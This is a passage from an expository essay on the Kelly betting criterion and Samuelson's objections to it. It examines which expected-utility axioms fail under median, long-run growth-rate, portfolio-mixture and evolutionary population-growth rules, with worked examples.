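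The disagreement remains if the investor can hold some cash. Given the first option and cash, the logarithmic agent stakes 42% of its wealth on the option, and its wealth grows by 10% a round in the long run. The square-root agent stakes 84%, and its long-run growth rate is exactly zero.

### A cautious investor who never converts

The square-root agent is bolder than a Kelly bettor, but Samuelson also had a more cautious agent, whom he called Harriet in letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba. According to Ziemba (2016), *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, her utility function is −1/W, where W is final wealth. This function rises steeply when wealth is small and flattens towards zero as wealth grows, so heavy losses greatly reduce her utility and huge wins add little to it.

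Suppose Harriet faces the coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. If the rounds are independent and she stakes the same fraction in each,

E[−1/Wₙ] = −(1/W₀) × E[1/R₁] × E[1/R₂] × … × E[1/Rₙ],

where Rᵢ is the factor by which her total wealth changes in round i. She wants the product to be as small as possible, so she makes each term as small as possible. With a stake f, each term is

½[1/(1 + 0.5f) + 1/(1 − 0.4f)],

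which is lowest at f ≈ 12.5%, about half the Kelly stake. The number of rounds doesn't enter into it. Letting her vary the stake as she wins or loses makes no difference either. In the last round 12.5% is best however much she has, so her prospects before that round are a constant times −1/W, and she faces the same problem one round earlier. Harriet stakes 12.5% whether she has one round ahead of her or a thousand.

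If she staked 25% like a Kelly bettor, each term would be ½(1/1.125 + 1/0.9), which is exactly 1. Harriet therefore values Kelly betting the same as not betting, over any number of rounds. After a thousand rounds, the Kelly stake produces a median of about 500 times the starting wealth, compared with about 105 times for her own stake of 12.5%, and it has about an 80% chance of finishing ahead. Yet she prefers her own stake, and values a thousand rounds of it as much as a sure 22-fold increase in wealth.

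The long-run theorem and Harriet's indifference are compatible because the roughly 4% of the Kelly bettor's thousand-round runs that end in a loss contribute about 96% of the average of 1/W. As the number of rounds grows, such runs become rarer but their losses become deeper, and for Harriet the two effects cancel exactly. Breiman's bound on the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's gives the same result. For a rival who never bets, that ratio is W₀/Wₙ, and its expected value here is 1, so Harriet is indifferent.

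Samuelson opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) by accepting the theorem, writing that the log maximiser "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". Someone whose tastes for risk differ from the log maximiser's can agree and still have no reason to adopt the rule.

### When "probably ahead" goes round in a circle

A defender of the Kelly rule might drop expected utility and instead choose whichever of two options is more likely to turn out better. Samuelson found in 1963 that this rule violates transitivity. Let X be slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, let Y change nothing, and let Z be slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But Z probably beats X, because X does better only when its small gain coincides with Z's small loss, which has a probability of about a quarter.

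An agent who always prefers the investment that will probably return more can have circular preferences. For example, red has a gross return of 2, 4 or 9, blue 1, 6 or 8, and green 3, 5 or 7, where each investment's three returns are equally likely and independent of the others'. Red returns more than blue in five of the nine equally likely pairs, blue returns more than green in five of nine, and green returns more than red in five of nine. The agent therefore prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and no utility function can represent these preferences.

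Repetition breaks this circle. The geometric means are 4.72 for green, 4.16 for red and 3.63 for blue. If the investor reinvests, the comparisons match this order after two rounds. Green beats red with probability 47/81 and blue with probability 48/81. Red beats blue with probability 41/81, and they tie with probability 6/81. As the rounds continue, the law of large numbers brings each investment's average growth close to its expected log return, so the investment with the higher expected log return is ahead with a probability close to 1. Ranking investments by expected log return can't produce a circle, because each investment has a single value.

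An investor with a finite life doesn't automatically get this protection. Three thirty-year investments that pay out only at maturity could have exactly these returns. Comparing them by which is more likely to be ahead after thirty years would then be as intransitive as it was for a single round.

### Maximising the median

Someone impressed by the Kelly bettor's typical result might naturally rank each option by its own median wealth. Medians are numbers, so this ranking is complete and transitive and avoids circular preferences, but it violates continuity and independence.

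Ranking options by their median violates independence. A 60% chance of $12, with nothing otherwise, has a median of $12, so it ranks above a sure $10. If the agent has only an 80% chance of receiving the chosen option, and otherwise gets nothing, the sure $10 becomes an 80% chance of $10, with a median of $10. The gamble becomes a 48% chance of $12, with a median of $0, so the ranking reverses. Continuity also fails, because a mixture of $10 and nothing has a median of either $10 or $0, so no such mixture is exactly as good as a sure $5.

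Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, finds the stake that, repeated over a fixed number of rounds, maximises the median, or any other quantile, of final wealth. Long's worked example is equivalent to the bets of Kelly's gambler, whose wire is right 60% of the time and whose best long-run stake is 20% of his wealth. If he makes only three bets, he wins all three with probability 21.6% and at least two with probability 64.8%, so his median result is two wins and a loss. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth on each bet, his median fortune is (1 + f)²(1 − f) times what he started with, which is highest when f is a third. That is the Kelly stake for a wire that is right two-thirds of the time, and Long calls the probabilities substituted in this way a "shadow law".

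For events with several outcomes, changing the bet can reorder the possible results and so change which one is the median. Long divides the possible bets into regions within which this order stays the same. Inside each region the problem is an ordinary Kelly problem with shadow probabilities, and if its solution falls outside the region, the region's best bet lies on the boundary. As the number of rounds grows, the best bet converges to the ordinary Kelly bet. Stewart Ethier had earlier proved the exact median result for two outcomes. For the fair coin toss of 1.5 or 0.6, the match is exact over any even number of rounds, because the median run is half heads.

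A more cautious gambler can choose a different quantile. Suppose Kelly's gambler wants to maximise the fortune he has at least a 90% chance of reaching. By Long's method, he should bet nothing if he has three rounds, and about 8% of his fortune each round if he has a hundred. As the number of rounds grows, his stake approaches 20%. So given enough time, a quantile maximiser, however cautious, turns into a Kelly bettor, unlike Harriet. The long-run argument is much stronger for people whose goals concern quantiles, but they have already given up the independence axiom.

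Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, consider a bettor who wants the best chance of reaching a target return after a fixed number of bets. This bettor is maximising expected utility with a very crude utility function, which is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. They find that the best strategies are approximately those of agents with power utilities, the family that includes both the logarithm and Harriet's −1/W. They say this resolves the tension between Kelly and Samuelson. The result is useful for translating between targets and attitudes to risk, but the bettor still has to choose a target, and Samuelson asked why everyone should choose the same one.

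### Seven hundred favourable bets

In 1986, Ziemba and Donald Hausch published a simulation of Kelly betting over a horizon that people might actually face. The bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each returning 1.14 per unit staked on average. The odds vary at random from even money, with a 57% chance of winning, to 5–1, with a 19% chance, so the Kelly stake ranges from 14% of current wealth down to 2.8%. Ziemba and Hausch ran the series 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and with half Kelly, which means staking half as much.

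| Final wealth, from 1,000 | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Best run | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Ziemba uses the worst run to concede one of Samuelson's points, that a bettor can make 700 bets with a 14% advantage, never borrow, and still lose 98% of the starting money. The same table also shows the rule's appeal, since full Kelly doubles the median and multiplies wealth more than a hundredfold in a sixth of the runs. Harriet's indifference extends to these bets, so she would find full Kelly betting, with its median of 17,269, exactly as good as keeping the 1,000.

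The means in the table are less reliable than the medians. A later simulation of the same model, with 2,000 runs, produced a best full Kelly result of about 319 million and a mean of about 524,000, more than ten times the earlier mean. A few runs with extremely high results dominate the mean, and 1,000 runs may not include any of them.

### What the defenders reply

Thorp uses a comparison to answer the complaint that the Kelly stake's lead builds slowly. Suppose one game gives the bettor an edge of 1.0% and another an edge of 1.1%. It takes about two million bets before the better game has an 84% chance of having paid more, yet nobody would call the choice between them unimportant. This is a fair answer to that complaint, but it doesn't answer Samuelson. Everyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the 1.1% game, because it offers the same prizes with a higher chance of winning.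 A Kelly stake has no such advantage over a smaller stake, because it does worse when luck is bad.

Thorp is sympathetic to caution in practice. A full Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting money is about x, so the chance of ever being down by half is about one in two. Thorp reports that most cautious gamblers find this uncomfortable and stake less. In the 51% game, halving the stake lowers the growth rate by only a quarter, and by Thorp's formula it cuts the chance of ever being down by half to about one in eight.

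Ziemba accepts that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct". He thinks no Kelly supporter had claimed otherwise, but reports Mike Stutzer's suggestion that Samuelson had in mind a claim or conjecture of Latané's. Ziemba defends the rule mostly on practical grounds, saying that it has worked well for bettors and funds that make many favourable bets. Their success can show that the rule makes some people rich, but this record includes few of the people ruined by heavy betting, and it can't show that Harriet is mistaken.

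Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, defended the rule on more theoretical grounds in *Investment for the Long Run* (1976) and again in 2006. If one portfolio has a higher expected log return than another, then with probability 1 it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Markowitz thought it "an unobjectionable use of language" to say that this portfolio does better in the long run. He did not infer that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should hold it, but he advised against taking more risk than the Kelly portfolio, because extra risk brings bigger swings and almost surely no faster growth. The square-root agent would ignore this advice, since its utility depends on final wealth and not on growth as such.

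Markowitz also identified the assumption behind the disagreement. Samuelson keeps the same utility function for final wealth as the game gets longer, and then the utility that Harriet gets from the Kelly rule never approaches what she gets from her own rule. If the utility function for the growth rate stays the same instead, the Kelly rule is asymptotically optimal, because the achieved growth rate settles near a single number and the rule makes that number as high as possible.

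The axioms are compatible with both assumptions. For a game of any given length, the growth rate is an increasing function of final wealth, so any utility function of one can be rewritten as a utility function of the other. The assumptions differ in how they compare games of different lengths. An agent with a fixed utility for growth rates assigns the same utility to 1% a round for ten rounds, a gain of about 10%, as to 1% a round for a thousand rounds, which multiplies wealth about 21,000 times. Such a utility function suits a fund manager judged by clients on annual returns better than it suits someone saving for retirement. Markowitz's result also holds only in the limit, and Robert Merton and Samuelson objected in 1974 that a limit of expected utilities need not be an expected utility.

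## Which axioms fail when only the infinite future counts?

Markowitz's defence of the Kelly rule keeps the utility of the growth rate fixed while the horizon lengthens. The limit-growth rule goes further and ignores everything except the rate in the limit. It ranks wealth processes, which describe how wealth might develop at dates 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If Xₜ is wealth at date t, and is always positive, the long-run growth rate is

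g(X) = lim (1/t) log Xₜ as t → ∞.

The rule ranks X at least as high as Y if g(X) ≥ g(Y) with probability 1. Because g is logarithmic, a rate of 2% means growth by a factor of e^0.02, or about 1.0202, per round.

When the rounds are independent and all have the same chances, g(X) is a single number, E[log R], so the ranking is complete and transitive. Peters and Adamou (2018) rely on this in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, and *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) uses the same argument to prove that growth-rate rankings of payments at uncertain dates are complete. The difficulties come from processes with no single growth rate and from the axioms about mixtures.

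### A sure gain that changes nothing

Suppose process Y gives an agent twice as much wealth as X at every date. Then (1/t) log Yₜ exceeds (1/t) log Xₜ by (1/t) log 2, which vanishes as t grows, so the rule ranks X and Y as equally good. The advantage can even grow without limit. If Yₜ is e^√t times Xₜ, an agent with Y is about 22,000 times richer than one with X after a hundred rounds and about 10⁴³ times richer after ten thousand, but the growth rates are still equal because √t/t goes to zero.

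This indifference is consistent with all four axioms, which allow an agent to be indifferent between any two options, but it violates monotonicity, the separate assumption that more wealth at every date is better.

Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, find the same insensitivity in a related measure. They calculate the sure growth rate that an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth finds as good as a given strategy, then let the horizon go to infinity. Two strategies can tie in the limit even though the investor strictly prefers one of them at every finite horizon. A tie means only that, for any fixed amount of growth per round, however small, the investor would not give up that amount to switch once the horizon is long enough.

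By this measure, a perfect forecast of how often good and bad rounds will occur has no value to an investor with a power utility function, such as the square root of wealth or Harriet's −1/W. The forecast may still be valuable at any horizon within the investor's lifetime.

### An opening toss

Suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides whether wealth grows at 2% a round for ever (heads) or stays constant for ever (tails). Compared with a process that is certain to grow at 1%, this process has a higher growth rate if the coin lands heads and a lower one if it lands tails. Neither growth rate is almost surely at least as high as the other, so the rule doesn't rank the two processes, and completeness fails.

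Peters and Adamou avoid such cases by requiring the long-run rate to exist and to equal the expected rate. A process with two possible regimes may not meet this requirement. But the opening toss creates a probability mixture of two ordinary processes, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to a set that contains every such mixture. If the rule covers only processes with a single rate, it is complete, but continuity and independence have no mixtures to apply to. Extending the rule to the mixtures makes it incomplete.

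On the larger set, continuity also fails. Let A grow at 2%, B at 1% and C at 0%. Any mixture of A and C grows at 2% with some probability and at 0% otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Independence still holds if A and B are each mixed with C using the same coin toss. If the toss gives C, both mixtures grow at the same rate. Otherwise, the comparison is the original one between A and B.

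The condition about the coin matters because the almost-sure comparison depends on how the processes are correlated, which a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery doesn't specify. Suppose two processes each start with a flip of their own fair coin, and each grows at 2% on heads and 0% on tails. They are the same lottery over growth rates, yet the rule can't compare them, because either coin might land heads while the other lands tails.

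### Processes with no rate at all

A process can lack a growth rate even if it involves no chance. Suppose wealth grows at 3% in round 1, stays constant in rounds 2 and 3, grows at 3% a round in rounds 4 to 7, stays constant in rounds 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The average growth rate is exactly 1% at the end of every constant block and close to 2% at the end of every later growing block. It swings between these values for ever, so the limit in the definition of g doesn't exist.

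Comparing processes directly settles some cases. We can rank X at least as high as Y if the lower limit of (1/t) log(Xₜ/Yₜ), the lowest level to which it keeps returning, is at least zero with probability 1. The alternating process then ranks above steady growth at 0.5%, since it eventually gets ahead and stays there. But it keeps gaining and losing the lead over steady growth at 1.5%, by ever larger factors, so those two remain incomparable.

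Ranking every process by its lowest long-run average would fill this gap, but it would ignore the good stretches. A complete ranking that also responds to smaller differences may be much harder to find. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) reports that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies two of its basic axioms and compares every pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The lowest-average ranking is explicit and compares every such pair, so it must violate at least one of those two axioms.

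### Living with an incomplete ranking

One response is to accept the gaps in the ranking. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) credits Aumann and Truman Bewley with showing that rationality need not require completeness. An agent that can't rank the opening toss against steady growth at 1% might lack an attitude to that kind of risk.

The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which represents an incomplete ranking with a set of utility functions, describes what is left. To apply it, we first remove the dependence on whose coin is whose. Rank X at least as high as Y if, for every rate r, X has at least as high a chance of growing at r or faster. This holds exactly when

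E[u(g(X))] ≥ E[u(g(Y))] for every increasing function u.

The set of utility functions therefore contains every increasing function of the growth rate. A function that flattens out at high rates gives the sure 1% a higher expected utility than the opening toss, while one that steepens gives it a lower one. Because the ranking depends on the function, the agent has no preference between the two options.

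If the possible rates lie in a bounded range, this ranking satisfies the theorem's conditions, which are transitivity, independence and a form of continuity suited to incomplete rankings. This form of continuity requires only that if a weak preference holds throughout a converging sequence of lotteries, it also holds at the limit. It doesn't require some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B.

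Aumann proved in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, an incomplete ranking has a single utility function that gives A higher expected utility than B whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B. A can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference. Here the average growth rate is such a function, and it adds comparisons that the agent doesn't make.

### Averaging the rates or taking the worst

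If we complete the ranking by average growth rate, the opening toss is as good as a sure 1%. This is expected utility with the growth rate as the outcome and u(g) = g, so it satisfies all four axioms for lotteries over rates. But it makes a rise from 0% to 1% worth as much as a rise from 1% to 2%. A more cautious agent could use a concave function of the rate and still satisfy the axioms. The long-run argument for the Kelly rule was supposed to remove the need for an attitude to risk, but the agent needs one here because repetition cannot even out a toss that happens only once.

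Judging gambles by their worst possible growth rate gives the toss a value of 0%. The probability of the bad regime doesn't matter under this rule, so a one-in-a-million chance of no growth is as bad as certain stagnation. Continuity fails because every mixture of 2% and 0% has a worst rate of 0%, so none is as good as 1%. Independence also fails. A sure 2% is better than a sure 1%, but if each has an even chance of being replaced by 0%, the two mixtures are equally good.

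Both completions also arise as limits of expected utility. Suppose an agent with a fixed utility function for final wealth faces the opening toss. The table gives the sure growth rate the agent would find as good as the toss.

| Utility of final wealth W | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| √W | 1.24% | 1.86% | 2% |
| log W | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| −1/W (Harriet) | 0.57% | 0.07% | 0% |

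An investor with a power utility less cautious than the logarithm ends up valuing the toss at its best rate, and a more cautious investor at its worst. Only the logarithm gives the average. Eden and colleagues find a similar division when shocks occur in every round. The less cautious investor's valuation depends on an unusually high frequency of good rounds and the more cautious investor's on an unusually low one, each adjusted for how quickly that frequency becomes improbable as the horizon grows. The opening toss needs no adjustment because its odds are even at every horizon.

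### Why a limit of expected utilities can fail the axioms

At every finite horizon, Harriet maximises expected utility and satisfies all four axioms. In the limit, she ranks processes by their worst rate, which violates continuity and independence. This illustrates Merton and Paul Samuelson's objection that a limit of expected utilities need not be an expected utility. According to Ziemba, they concluded that criteria based on the mean of log wealth, or on its mean and variance, are inconsistent with expected utility theory.

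Merton and Samuelson (1972), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, also identify a subtler mistake, which is to replace the true distribution of a long-horizon investor's wealth with a log-normal one and then maximise expected utility. The log-normal distribution depends only on the mean and variance of log wealth. The replacement is motivated by the central limit theorem, which implies that the logarithm of wealth after many independent rounds is approximately normally distributed once suitably rescaled.

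The coin toss with factors of 1.5 and 0.6 shows the error. If a bettor starts with £100 and stakes everything for a hundred rounds, the expected final wealth is £13,150, but the log-normal distribution with the same mean and variance of log wealth gives about £18,600. After a thousand rounds, the log-normal estimate is about 32 times too high. The approximation keeps improving for typical results, but expected wealth depends on extremely lucky runs, where the approximation is poor. Merton and Samuelson do find a valid version of the argument, in which the investor divides a fixed horizon into more and more independent sub-intervals.

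### Luenberger's answer

David Luenberger replied in *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (1993), which starts from preferences over infinite, non-random sequences of wealth instead of from expected utility. He assumes that these are tail preferences, meaning that changing wealth at finitely many dates never affects the ranking. He then extends them to random sequences. If a random sequence turns out, with probability 1, to be exactly as good as some fixed sequence, the agent treats the two as equally good.

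This extension works because of a zero-one law. Swapping the returns of a few early rounds changes wealth only at the dates in between. A tail preference doesn't depend on those dates, so the swap doesn't affect it. By the Hewitt–Savage theorem, if the rounds are independent and identically distributed, any event unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1. A numerical utility based on the tail therefore takes the same value on almost every path, and the agent has no risk left to evaluate.

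Luenberger calls a tail utility "simple" if it is the limit of some function of wealth and time. Under suitable conditions, every simple tail utility depends only on the expected logarithm of the one-period return. Miller (1975), in *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite*, had already shown that maximising expected log in each period is optimal for an investor whose utility depends only on the tail.

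Luenberger's "compound" utilities also account for how log wealth deviates from its trend, and under suitable conditions they depend on both the mean and the variance of the log return. The variance can still matter when only the infinite future counts because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations from trend keep growing in proportion to σ√(2t log log t), where σ² is the variance. Investors with these utilities can therefore choose different trade-offs between mean and variance.

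One such trade-off, the mean minus half the variance, comes close to Harriet's preferences. For the coin toss, it scores a 25% stake at almost exactly zero and a 12.5% stake at 0.31% a round, which match her valuations. But Harriet has a reason to accept slower growth that an agent with tail preferences lacks, since she fears the runs that leave her poor at a finite horizon. With probability 1, the 25% stake eventually moves ahead of the 12.5% stake on the same tosses and stays ahead. Preferring the smaller stake therefore means preferring less wealth at all but finitely many dates, and those exceptions have no effect on a tail preference.

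Luenberger's argument for the expected logarithm is more convincing, but only for someone who accepts tail preferences. Such a person does not care whether the sequence begins with forty years of poverty, as long as the rest is unchanged. The argument also needs independent rounds. If an opening coin toss affects all later rounds, the tail utility takes one value on heads and another on tails, and the agent again needs an attitude to risk to weigh them.

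### Lawson's axioms

Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, tries to derive growth maximisation from axioms that resemble the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones. He wanted to give a formal basis to ergodicity economics, a programme that models people as maximising the growth of their wealth over time. Preferences over wealth processes must be complete and transitive and satisfy an Archimedean axiom (a form of continuity), independence and monotonicity. A final "ergodicity" axiom requires the agent to rank processes by the long-run growth rate of f(Xₜ), where f is an increasing function such as the logarithm.

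Lawson defines a mixture of X and Y with share α as the process αXₜ + (1 − α)Yₜ. The agent puts a share α of its starting wealth into X and the rest into Y, then never moves money between them. The result is a portfolio in which the agent holds both X and Y, whereas a probability mixture in expected utility theory gives the agent only one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for independence because the prizes of a lottery can't be had together, so their argument doesn't apply here.

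If X grows faster than Y, a portfolio with any positive share of X eventually grows at X's rate. The portfolio is worth at least αXₜ, and a constant factor such as α doesn't affect the growth rate. It is also worth no more than the larger of Xₜ and Yₜ, so it can't grow faster than X. Hence

g(αX + (1 − α)Y) = max(g(X), g(Y)) for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

This contradicts the Archimedean axiom when f is the logarithm. Let X, Y and Z grow at 2%, 1% and 0%. The axiom requires that some portfolio of X and Z, with a positive share of X, be worse than Y. But every such portfolio grows at 2% in the long run. Even with 1% of the starting wealth in X, the portfolio overtakes Y after about 460 rounds.

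Independence fails in its strict form. Y is better than Z, so a half-and-half portfolio of Y and X should be better than one of Z and X, but both grow at 2%. If the agent instead restores the original shares after every round, the ranking can even reverse. Holding cash has a higher growth rate than staking everything on the coin toss. But if each option is mixed with cash, with three quarters of the portfolio in the added cash, the mix with the toss grows at 0.62% a round, while the mix of cash with cash still doesn't grow.

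Lawson's representation theorem assigns each process a value L such that the value of a portfolio is the weighted average of its parts' values. Log growth rates can't serve as these values, because the growth rate of a portfolio is the maximum of its parts' rates. The axioms fit much better when f(x) = x and wealth grows by addition. If one process gains £3 a round and another gains £1, a portfolio split equally between them gains £2.

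Log growth works with a different kind of mixture, in which the agent keeps all its wealth in X for a fixed share α of the rounds and in Y for the rest. If returns are independent and each process has the same chances in every round, the growth rate is αg(X) + (1 − α)g(Y), and both continuity and independence hold. For example, spending half the rounds at 2% and half at 0% is exactly as good as growing at 1% throughout. But this mixes schedules, so we can't use it to rank gambles.

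Another weakness is that Lawson assumes the growth ranking through the ergodicity axiom, which requires the agent to prefer whichever process has the higher long-run growth rate. The other axioms therefore don't provide a reason to care about growth. Lawson also sketches a proof of a theorem that wrongly equates the expected value of f(Xₜ) with its long-run growth rate. If wealth starts at 1 and grows by 1% each round, log wealth is about 0.1 after ten rounds and 0.2 after twenty, while its growth rate stays at about 0.01 per round. Peters and Adamou avoid this error by equating the long-run rate with the expected rate of change.

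*Numéraire-invariant preferences in financial modeling* (2009) derives logarithmic utility without assuming that the agent cares about growth. Its main condition is that preferences do not depend on the unit in which the agent measures wealth, even if that unit's own value is uncertain. Changing the unit multiplies every option's payoff R by the same random factor Z. Since E[log(ZR)] = E[log Z] + E[log R], the expected-log ranking stays the same. A ranking by the expected square root can change, because Z may be high when one of the options pays well.

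## Why does the growth of a whole population break independence?

Lawson's portfolios violate independence because the agent holds both options at once instead of getting one of them. A population can combine behaviours in much the same way, with some members following one and the rest another. The population-growth rule favours whichever behaviour or combination makes the whole population grow fastest. It comes from evolutionary biology, where an inherited behaviour becomes common if those who follow it multiply faster than the others.

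### Robson's model

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asks which attitude to risk would spread in this way. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, give the simplest version of the model. Each individual lives for one period, leaves a random number of offspring and dies. The offspring behave as their parent did.

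Suppose a behaviour yields 3 offspring or 1, with equal chances. If the risk is individual, meaning that each parent's outcome is drawn separately, a large population averages almost exactly 2 offspring per parent. It therefore doubles every generation, a growth rate of log 2, or 0.693. Growth depends only on the expected number of offspring. When the prizes are amounts of food, let ψ(x) be the expected number of offspring of a parent that gets x. The behaviour with the highest expected ψ spreads. This is expected utility maximisation with ψ as the utility function, so all four axioms hold.

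If the risk is shared, every parent has 3 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. In the long run the population grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation, which is the geometric mean of the two and gives a growth rate of 0.549.

Most real risks are partly individual and partly shared. Let πₛ be the probability of a shared state s, such as a wet year, and let mₛ be the average number of offspring per member in that state. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the growth rate as

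g = Σ πₛ log mₛ.

The formula averages individual luck inside the logarithm, in mₛ, and shared luck outside it, in the sum. It assumes a population large enough for individual luck to cancel out. In a population of N members, the cancellation is incomplete, and by John Gillespie's approximation individual luck reduces fitness by the variance in offspring divided by N.

### Rain and sun

Behaviour R yields 3 offspring in a rainy year and 1 in a sunny year. Behaviour S yields the reverse, and rain and sun are equally likely. The table also includes an improved version of R that yields 0.1 more offspring in either kind of year.

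| Population | Average offspring, rain | Average offspring, sun | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows R | 3 | 1 | 0.549 |
| Everyone follows S | 1 | 3 | 0.549 |
| Half R, half S | 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Everyone follows improved R | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.613 |
| Half improved R, half S | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.718 |

R and S are equally good, so independence requires a half-and-half mixture of them to be as good as either. But if each member tosses its own coin to choose between them, the population grows at 0.693, faster than with either alone. Mixing can even reverse a ranking. Improved R is better than S, so independence requires it to be better than a half-and-half mixture of the two, but the mixture grows at 0.718 and improved R at only 0.613. The other three axioms hold for these mixtures. The ranking is complete and transitive because each population has a single growth rate, and continuous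 because that rate changes smoothly with the proportions.

The rule can also favour a gamble that is worse for every member. When members of a population toss coins to choose between R and S, each has an even chance of 3 offspring or 1. Improved R gives each an even chance of 3.1 or 1.1, which stochastically dominates the coin toss: for any number, the chance of having at least that many offspring is as high or higher. But the population that follows improved R grows more slowly, because all its members have their bad years together.

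Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, recounts a starker example of Robson's. In one population, a single coin toss decides whether everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1. In the other, each member separately has an even chance of 8.5 or 1. Anyone who cared only about their own offspring would choose the first population, but its logarithmic growth rate is 1.10, compared with 1.56 for the second.

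Robson describes two cases from biology. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan imagined animals whose fur turns white or stays dark each autumn. If white animals die in clear winters and dark ones die in snowy winters, a population that is all one colour eventually dies out. If each animal's colour is random, half of them survive every winter.

In Theodore Bergstrom's example, squirrels that store enough food for a long winter have a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn, while those that store only enough for a short one have a 3/4 chance. A population that never prepares for a long winter dies out in the first one. If the probability of a long winter is α, and α is at most 1/3, the best proportion of squirrels to prepare for one is 3α. If one winter in a hundred is long, that is 3%.

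A population can benefit from mixing even if none of its members choose at random. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between 1 offspring for certain and a shared risk of 4 or 0.25, with equal chances. If everyone chooses alike, the population doesn't grow, but if half take the risk, it grows by 25% a generation. Members can divide in this way because they differ in their attitudes to risk. In simulations, a population whose members all satisfied the axioms achieved 99.85% of the best possible growth when their utility functions ranged evenly from linear, through the logarithm, to Harriet's −1/W.

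### One coin or many

Suppose one coin decides for everyone whether the population follows R or S this year. The population grows at 0.549 whichever way the coin lands, so the mixture is as good as R or S, as independence requires. In general, when everyone shares a coin, the mixture's growth rate is the average of the options' growth rates. Maximising growth is therefore the same as maximising expected utility when the outcome is the factor by which the whole population grows and the utility function is the logarithm.

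With separate coins, the population's growth rate is the logarithm of the average number of offspring, which raises it to 0.693. Each individual has an even chance of 3 offspring or 1 whether or not the coin is shared, so for an individual who reduces compound lotteries, the two arrangements are the same lottery. The population-growth rule ranks them differently, so it doesn't reduce compound lotteries in this way. Some economic models of two-stage preferences likewise treat the stages of a gamble differently.

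R, S and the mixture with separate coins all give an individual the same lottery, but they produce different growth rates. As Okasha points out, an individual's own probabilities don't contain enough information for the rule to rank the options. The rule therefore isn't well defined as a ranking of individual lotteries, which is a more basic problem than violating independence.

Okasha explains how Philip Curry restored expected utility for individuals. Curry defined the outcome as an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same year, rather than the number alone. In the half-and-half population the average is always 2, so R gives 1.5 times the average in rain and half of it in sun. R and S both have an expected value of 1, so the individual is indifferent between them, and tossing a coin is no better than choosing either. If 60% of the population followed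 R, the expected values would be 0.96 for R and 1.06 for S, and individuals would do better to switch to S.

When a population has the fastest-growing mixture, no available behaviour has an expected relative number of offspring above 1. This is closely related to Breiman's bound on the ratio of a rival's fortune to the expected-log bettor's. In the population that mixes R and S, improved R would have an expected relative number of 1.05, so adding some of it would increase growth. The fastest-growing mixture of improved R and S has about 55% following improved R and grows at 0.719.

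Okasha doubts that many animals could keep track of how their offspring compare with the population average. If they respond only to their own offspring, or to food and sex, natural selection may leave them with preferences that violate independence. Okasha also cites experiments in which rats violated independence much as people do. But the model does not explain the Allais choices, because each person draws their own ticket and the model predicts expected utility for such individual risks. In 2001 Robson listed the Allais pattern among the puzzles that evolutionary models had yet to address.

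### Portfolios and costly information

An investor who puts half their wealth in R and half in S, and restores that split every round, has the same growth rate as the half-and-half population. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023) show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that, in general, finding the fastest-growing combination of behaviours under shared risk is the same problem as finding the portfolio with the highest expected log return.

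This investor does not violate independence, because a portfolio split equally between R and S is a new asset that doubles in value in any weather, and the expected-log rule ranks its return like any other. The population appears to violate the axiom only because each member's coin toss is a probability mixture for that member but diversifies the population's total.

The same problem is also equivalent to one in the theory of rational inattention, which studies agents for whom gathering information lowers their payoff. Suppose an agent's payoff is log 3 when its action matches the weather and 0 when it doesn't. The agent may learn something about the weather first, but this lowers its payoff by the mutual information between weather and action, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The agent does best by matching the weather 75% of the time. Its expected payoff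 is then 0.824 before subtracting 0.131 for the information, and 0.693 after, which is exactly the growth rate of the half-and-half population.

The population achieves this without any information about the weather. In a rainy year, the half that follows R produces three quarters of the next generation. A researcher who surveyed the offspring would find that 75% had parents whose behaviour matched the weather, and might conclude that the parents had consulted a forecast.

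An earlier version of the paper, Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), uses this equivalence to study inequality. If many investors each toss a coin to choose between R and S every round and keep their own returns, nearly all the wealth ends up with those who happened to match the weather about 75% of the time. This group shrinks by about 12% a round.

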